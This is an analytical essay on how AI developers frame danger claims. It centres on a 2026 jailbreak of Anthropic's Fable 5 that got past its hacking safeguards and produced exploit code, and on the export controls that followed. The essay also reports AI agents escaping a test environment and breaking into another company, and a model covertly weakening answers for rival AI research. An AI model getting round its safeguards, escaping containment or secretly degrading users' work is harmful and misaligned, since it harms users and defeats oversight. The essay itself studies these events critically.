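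The government already had a voluntary route for releases of this kind, under President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

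Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found the bypass, a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it look for software flaws despite the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but added that the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models were a concern. Amazon trains its own models, but with so much invested in Anthropic, it had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's problem.

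On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Anthropic answered that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. At 5.21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

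Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, according to Freifeld and Shepardson, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, focused on the company's behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports him saying that the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls.

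A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic disputed that the bypass mattered and did not withdraw the model by the deadline, which an official could reasonably call a refusal and the company a request for evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a House committee a fuller defence of the order in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes Kessler saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. Kessler also said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit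 a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. That makes the route less voluntary than its text suggests.

The order probably had other causes besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models.

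The way Lutnick relaxed the order also suggests that officials cared about who had access. On 26 June, as Mayer Brown explains, he exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The government therefore first lifted the requirement, for users it trusted, on the version without hacking safeguards, while still restricting the version that had them.

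Anthropic's own warnings may have helped the government's case. Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis novel and doubtful in several respects, but writes that the public record supported the finding about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities. Much of that record came from Anthropic. Kahn quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on companies that keep presenting their products as weapons: "eventually a government takes you at your word". The remark is fair about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable hacking model in the world, but less so about Fable 5, which Anthropic had described as safe because of its safeguards.

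### Anthropic's accounts of 12 and 30 June

Anthropic replied to the order within hours, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It published a longer account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls.

| Point | 12 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bypass | Not named | Amazon researchers |
| What Fable 5 did | Found a small number of minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about | Found a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw |
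| How serious it was | "Narrow" and not universal | A borderline case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work" |
| Comparison with other models | Other public models find the same flaws without a bypass; GPT-5.5 named | Three named models found the same flaws; all eight models tried reproduced the exploit demonstration |
| Anthropic's evidence | A demonstration, spoken evidence from officials, and a report it believed lay behind the order | Over two weeks of review with the government, Amazon and others |
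| Remedy | None announced | A new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| View of the order | A misunderstanding, and a standard that would halt the industry's releases | A "constructive resolution", with a call for common rules |

The most important difference is the exploit code. Finding a flaw is ordinary defensive work, but writing code that exploits it is closer to an attack, although defenders also do this to prove that a flaw is real. The 12 June statement does not contradict the later one, but a reader would have concluded from it that the model had only found flaws, which Anthropic did not say.

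Whether the omission was deliberate depends on what Anthropic knew that evening. It wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. If this was Amazon's full report, Anthropic had probably seen the exploit code and left it out, which would be selective emphasis. If the company had seen only part of the evidence, the later account is an honest correction. Anthropic had only a few hours to prepare the statement, and it promised more details within a day.

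Anthropic made a clearer omission about AISI. On 9 June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one. On 12 June it repeated the first point and left out the second, though it referred readers to the launch post. It also wrote that it had received no worrying narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's partial bypass, unless "harmful result" means damage outside a test.

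Others supported Anthropic's account of the bypass. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the findings told Fortune (2026) that the research was not aimed at offensive uses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, according to Freifeld and Shepardson. The letter shows what specialists thought of the policy, but most signatories had probably not seen Amazon's report.

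Fox Business, citing administration officials, gives a very different account. It reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If this refers to the same bypass, it contradicts Anthropic's description of it as narrow. Officials have published no test results, and Anthropic has published only a summary of its own.

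### The retests and the new classifier

To assess how serious the bypass was, Anthropic gave the same work to other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. For the single exploit, it tried eight models, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

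If these results are right, Amazon's examples posed almost no marginal risk, because an attacker could have used another model. But the results do not show what else an attacker could have done with the bypass. The tasks were easy enough for eight models to do, so Fable 5 would look no better than the others on them even if the bypass had unlocked all of its abilities. Anthropic could have tested whether it had by applying the same method to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that "the reported technique did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which describes what the researchers saw but not necessarily what the method could do.

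Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The figure of over 99% applies only to that technique, and the company did not say how many attempts it had tested. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that in the rare cases where the model responds, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also monitors accounts for repeated attempts.

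If Anthropic's retests are right, the fix did less than the percentage suggests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit in those tests. An attacker might get the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stopped the request. Anthropic also said the classifier would block ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a publisher that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reports complaints after the relaunch about tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions.

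Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so the public has only Anthropic's account of them. The verdict is surprising because CAISI belongs to the department that had restricted the model, and Kessler had pointed to CAISI when asked who assessed the risk. Safeguards can be very strong and still have a gap, and officials worried about foreign spies might object to the models however strong the safeguards were. CAISI's test report would show which of these explains why the department restricted a model whose safeguards CAISI praised, and whether the testers examined Amazon's bypass or the safeguards in general.

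The government did not credit the classifier when it explained its decision. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Center for AI Safety quotes another post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic was still under pressure when it published its 30 June account. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. This pressure may explain why the company's tone towards the government softened so much, though its description of the bypass changed much less.

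### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

No agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity existed in June, so Anthropic and the government could not settle whether "narrow" meant harmless. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

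- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

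Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic notes that the model behaves the same way in both cases and only the baseline has changed.

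As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's bypass would provide no capability gain and so would rate CJS-0, which would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. The scale is a reasonable way to avoid alarm over information anyone can get, but its baseline rises whenever rivals release better models. Assessors may also stop once they find no capability gain, and never consider breadth. A bypass that worked on many kinds of target could then get the lowest rating because researchers had tried it only on easy flaws, unless someone used their discretion to raise it.

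The same publication weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. On 30 June, the company described what the bypass allowed as routine defensive work. In its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, it put exploit development under "high-risk dual use" and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It put finding flaws that other models can already find in a lower-risk group. By this list, most of what Amazon got from the model was minor, but the safeguards apparently should have stopped the exploit code.

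### The matching test applied

| Date | Claim | Object | Baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview is too capable at hacking for general release | Underlying model | Human experts and earlier models | Wide access before strong safeguards exist |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 is the strongest hacking model in the world | Underlying model | All other models | Vetted partners, hacking classifiers off |
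| 9 June | Fable 5 is safe for general use | Deployed service | None given for "safe" | Safeguards on, some users trying to defeat them |
| 12 June | The bypass gives attackers nothing they lack | Deployed service | Other public models | One bypass, on the code in the demonstration |
| 30 June | The bypass exposed no unique abilities | Deployed service | Less capable models | The same bypass, after retests |

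The first row paraphrases Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model.

April's warning and June's safety claim are compatible because the warning was about the underlying model and the safety claim was about the deployed service. The warning concerned an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but according to Fable 5's system card, Mythos 5 scored modestly higher on hacking tests, so the underlying danger had, if anything, grown. The claim that Fable 5 was safe therefore depended entirely on its safeguards.

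Anthropic's claims that Mythos 5 was uniquely powerful and that the bypass offered nothing unique are consistent, because a method can get past a safeguard without reaching everything behind it. But the two claims use different baselines. At launch, Anthropic compared its models with others to show how powerful they were, and it described the risk of Mythos-class models as help that people could not get from other sources, such as search engines. After the order, it compared the bypass's output with what rival models could do, which made the danger sound small.

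Anthropic had published part of that comparison before the order, in the 9 June system card. It wrote that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because its classifiers passed such requests to that model. Anyone who read this would have understood "safe" to mean roughly as safe as a model already on sale, but a typical customer would not have found it in a document of more than 300 pages. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came only after the order.

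### A company minimising, or one repeating itself

A critic can argue that Anthropic played down the danger when it had most to lose. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, it had confidentially filed to go public, and the order had just removed its best products from the market. Its statement that evening left out AISI's progress and the exploit code, though Anthropic may not have known about the code. The statement also introduced a baseline that made the bypass look trivial, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Eighteen days later, Anthropic had a fix for a problem it still described as harmless, which could mean the problem was worse than it had admitted.

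Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company applied a distinction it had published on 9 June, three days before the order. It had said then that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, that this model was dangerous without safeguards, and that some jailbreaks would probably succeed. It withdrew none of this on 12 June. The fix shows little about how serious the bypass was, because a company whose products are off the market would probably fix even a minor one to get them back on sale.

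The 9 June documents show that Anthropic did not invent the distinction between model and service to escape the order. Its 30 June account also counts against a general retreat. Anthropic still wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and that this made it uniquely attractive to criminals. Anthropic is unlikely to have volunteered that if it wanted to appear harmless to the government. In the system card for a successor, Fable 5.1, it later said that the new model would allow some searching for vulnerabilities, which suggests that it really did consider this work low-risk.

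The 12 June statement is the critics' best evidence. It left out AISI's progress, which Anthropic itself had reported three days earlier, so its emphasis was selective. The public evidence does not show that the company lied about the bypass or that its view of the underlying model changed.

Amazon's report would help most to settle the remaining questions, because it would show whether the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said. The date Anthropic received the full version would show whether the company knew about the exploit code on 12 June. Anthropic could also publish the full results of its retests, including any on harder flaws, and the dates of its pre-launch safeguard tests.

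The government has disclosed even less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in June that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The public knows about Lutnick's first letter from journalists who obtained copies. Without the risk assessment that Kessler described, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials had evidence that the bypass was dangerous or acted mainly because they no longer trusted Anthropic to control who used its models.

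## Claims of danger that bear on competitors

When a developer calls AI models dangerous, it may mean its own model, a rival's, or every model above some level of ability. All of these claims can affect competitors, but in different ways, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | How it could help the speaker | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is dangerously powerful" | It advertises the model to customers, investors and recruits | Outside tests of the model against earlier ones |
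| "Our rival's model is dangerous" | It turns customers and governments away from the rival | The same tests on both companies' models |
| "Models like ours should be restricted" | It may burden rivals more than the speaker | The terms of the restriction, including whether they bind the speaker |

A company can gain as much from a true warning as from a false one, so showing that it gains does not show that the warning is wrong.

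### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company wrote that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a smaller version instead, which MIT Technology Review puts at 8% of the full size.

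The model's selling point was also its danger, since a model that writes convincing prose can also write convincing spam. In its post, OpenAI described the model's samples as being of "unprecedented quality" and advertised jobs. But the warning was mild. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

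In May 2019 OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2, partly because many others could already train something similar, an early argument from marginal risk. It released the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That proved little about the full model, because few people outside OpenAI and its partners had been able to use it.

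In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to release models in stages so that society could adapt. The warning may still have been sincere even if it looks excessive seven years later, and OpenAI had admitted its doubts at the time.

### The argument that danger is advertising

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can double as advertisements for AI's power. Critics who go further and call the warnings marketing rely on an argument with three premises:

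1. A warning that a model is dangerous signals that the model is powerful.
2. A reputation for power raises a company's sales and valuation.
3. The warnings go further than the evidence.
4. Therefore, the warnings are marketing.

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Anthropic had recently restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Amodei had just repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis".

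By September, Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, was issuing warnings too. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he and other OpenAI leaders said AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase. New evidence could explain the change. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, so it had a powerful new product to sell.

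A harsher accusation comes from Uljan Sharka, founder of Domyn, which the EU chose to build an open-source frontier model for Europe. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) quotes him calling the two companies' safety concerns "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation". Sharka says AI has stopped improving much and developers train the frightening behaviour into their models. In his view, they then talk of doom to support their valuations before selling shares, and to gain time to build what they have promised.

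Domyn sells AI systems that customers own and control, so it gains if customers distrust the American companies. Sharka's evidence is his own experience of building AI. His claim about progress is hard to defend, because less than three weeks before the interview appeared, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has also criticised AI leaders for spreading fear, though mainly about jobs. Nvidia would lose sales if governments slowed AI development. Amodei replies in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) that he discusses remedies in every interview, and that short social media clips make his warnings look like a stunt.

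### Does danger sell?

Only some kinds of danger suggest that a model is also useful. A bank that hears a model can break into almost any system may want to use it to check the bank's own defences. The bank has less reason to want a model that might escape its owner's control.

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This would be an odd message for customers, but investors might conclude that such powerful technology will be very valuable, and Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either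 a blunder or calculated marketing.

Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Coxon left before his shares vested, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, so he would not profit from a higher valuation. He also said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If so, their claims do vary by audience, but the companies are playing down the danger in public, which counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing.

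Fear can also drive customers away. Axios cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the companies as in "full panic" about public hostility. Anthropic's warnings may have strengthened the government's case for the order that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

In late 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected more broadly that if talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been talking about it constantly. Only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had dismissed the idea, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value nevertheless rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

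The comparison is weaker for start-ups, which have to persuade investors to fund products that don't exist yet. A reader of the newsletter suggested that Altman had used extinction fears to attract money and then played them down once OpenAI could profit without them. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he said he didn't think people would go extinct. The journalist largely accepted that someone might have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman had believed his 2015 warning.

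### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

If a warning concerns a specific ability, such as hacking, outsiders can test whether it goes further than the evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two months after Anthropic restricted the model. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and Epoch AI assessed the two separately.

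For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some sceptics pointed to tests on which GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Others were too easy to separate the models, because both scored close to the maximum. On a harder test, a simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also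 described the model as a step up from its predecessors. One of the tests behind Epoch AI's result came from Anthropic, but the institute's tests and two other public ones also showed large jumps.

Evidence about finding flaws was less clear, because no available test was hard enough to measure the difference. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models, so the organisations were also spending much more on the search. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model.

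A start-up called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. To measure the gain in finding flaws, testers would need to give old and new models the same code and budget.

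The evidence therefore contradicts the charge that Mythos's exploit capabilities were exaggerated, but leaves open whether its ability to find flaws was. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50". Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about global risks, had been criticized for an alarmed video about Mythos.

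### Private evidence and convenient beliefs

Nobody can test a warning of human extinction in this way, and Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". OpenAI and Anthropic told VandeHei that their fears come from private testing and from models that Sharka has never seen. Developers do work with models for weeks before release and see early results from later models months in advance.

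That could explain why an honest insider would be more worried than an outsider, but a company that had invented the danger could conveniently give the same explanation. Once the company releases the model, outsiders can compare it with the warning, as Epoch AI did for Mythos, though they cannot do this for a prediction about models that nobody has built.

The warnings could be sincere even if all three premises were true. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, takes this view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written just after the June order. He sympathises with people who call Anthropic's statements scaremongering, but accepts that Mythos was probably more capable and that the cautious release was justified. He thinks Anthropic's safety reasons persuade people because the company believes them, even though they also suit its business.

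Thompson cites, as one example, Anthropic's decision with Fable 5 to start keeping records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. Anthropic said it needed the records to stop jailbreaks and would not train models on them. Thompson suspects it eventually will, because the data is valuable. This is speculation, but his underlying point is reasonable. People can sincerely believe a safety argument and still examine it less critically when it makes them money. His theory fits less well when a precaution is expensive, as when Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview to the public.

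### Claims about DeepSeek and distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. Two months later, OpenAI answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also wrote that its models were more willing than others to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

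Lehane warned of possible manipulation but gave no example of it. Testers can check the claim about crimes by putting the same requests to several models, and OpenAI linked to a security evaluation by the technology company Cisco. Lehane wrote that R1's reasoning was at best on a par with that of several American models. The danger he described came from who controlled DeepSeek and how readily its models answered harmful requests, rather than from unusual capability.

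OpenAI's recommendations treated foreign and American models differently. For data centres in allied countries, it suggested banning Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. For American developers, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the government that would protect participating companies from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. That may be true, but both proposals would also have helped OpenAI commercially. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that Anthropic raised concerns about R1 in its own response.

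By 2026 the complaints centred on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was distilling American models to "free-ride" on their developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood testified to the same committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

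The White House took up the accusation in a memo by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios warned that foreign companies could use distillation to offer seemingly comparable models at a fraction of the cost, and that it also lets them strip out security protocols.

Only the last of these complaints is a safety claim. Free-riding and low prices harm American developers' business whether or not the copied model is dangerous. Proof that DeepSeek had copied a model would not show that the copy was less safe, so researchers would have to test that by sending the same dangerous requests to the original and the copy.

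Developers don't need a safety argument to hold back a competitor. In October 2022, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it before the AI company Stability, or anyone else, released one. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It shows that Altman considered the effect on rivals when deciding whether to release a model, although the email is not about safety.

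### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less useful for building frontier AI. Anthropic explained in the system card, which Thompson quotes, that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic named no company, did not claim that any rival's safeguards were worse, and said it was unsure how severe the risk was.

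Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Unlike the safeguards on hacking and biology, they applied without notifying the user. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, because Anthropic had altered the request or adjusted the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

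*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected to the limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, who was then at a think tank and was working for OpenAI by September, called the limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopoly.

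Anthropic had defended the limits in the system card. It wrote that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that the limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The day after the launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the limits. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to Thompson, Fable 5 would now pass these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

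Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, so users could tell when they were getting weaker help. This addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about unequal access. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own use of Fable 5's underlying model for research also adds to the danger. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but the passage Thompson quotes does not include that comparison.

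In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar claim that plainly included his own company, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such calls by pointing out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

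A claim about a competitor can also change the safeguards a developer requires of itself. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, mentioned or implied a comparison with rivals' models.

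Under its policy at the time, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

OpenAI's framework set more conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival. The company would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

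Meta's definition of danger included a comparison with other models. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". A rival's release could therefore move a Meta model below the threshold even if Meta changed nothing.

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards cost money and frustrate honest users. If attackers can get the same help from a rival without safeguards, a careful developer may lose business without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable and that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they doubt that companies can meet the conditions the argument depends on.

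The hypothetical toxin trial shows one of those conditions. The success rate was 11% with the developer's deployed service, 30% with its underlying model and 28% with a rival's free model. The developer could therefore argue that removing its safeguards would add only two successes per hundred beyond what the rival's model already allows.

This assumes that every attacker knows about the rival's model and would switch to it. Suppose 1,000 people try to make the toxin: 400 use the rival's model, and 600 use the developer's service because they haven't heard of the alternative or find it hard to run. With the safeguards on, 112 people succeed with the rival's model and 66 with the service, for a total of 178. Without the safeguards, 180 people succeed with the service, and the total rises to 292. OpenAI's clause would not permit a change this large, since the company would have to stay more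 protective than its rival, but a smaller reduction in safeguards could still add to the harm.

Other hazards fit the argument even less well. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, each additional service with the same fault exposes more people. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths.

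A developer must also judge a rival's model correctly, although it often struggles to judge its own. It may have to rely on the rival's public statements, which can exaggerate the model's abilities, and it may know little about undisclosed safeguards. If one company exaggerates its model's dangers to impress customers, another could cite that claim as grounds for weakening its own safeguards.

The developer also has a commercial reason to conclude that a rival is careless, because that conclusion could help it justify cheaper safeguards of its own and persuade a government to restrict the rival. OpenAI's 2025 complaints about DeepSeek would not have triggered OpenAI's own clause, because identity fraud is much less severe than the harms the framework covers. A credible claim that DeepSeek had released a model able to help people make biological weapons might have triggered it.

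Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using one of these clauses. If one did, it could still truthfully say that a new model met its safety framework, even though the framework required less protection than before. Anyone comparing that claim with an earlier one would need to know about the change. OpenAI's framework required the company to announce such a change, and Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk.

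## What developers told lawmakers, 2022 to 2026

Several developers that publicly warn about AI's dangers have also opposed laws meant to make it safer. A company can do this without claiming that its models are safe, since it can believe both that they are dangerous and that a particular bill would not help. Critics nevertheless treat the opposition as strong evidence that developers change their safety claims depending on the audience.

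### When opposing a law implies a safety claim

Someone who judges a law only by the harm it would prevent and the money it would cost will oppose it only if they believe the danger is below a certain level. Suppose a class of models causes an expected harm of H dollars a year, and a law would remove a fraction r of that harm at a cost of C dollars a year. An opponent who weighs only these numbers must believe that H is less than C/r. If the law would cost $1 billion a year and remove a tenth of the harm, that opponent must put the expected harm below $10 billion a year.

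A developer can avoid that conclusion by arguing that the law would prevent almost none of the harm, or would increase it by helping less careful competitors abroad. Opposition alone is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the developer thinks its models are. But a developer that gives a severe warning has fewer good reasons to oppose a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI at roughly 25%, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anyone who believes that needs a strong argument to oppose a law that might lower the chance by even one percentage point.

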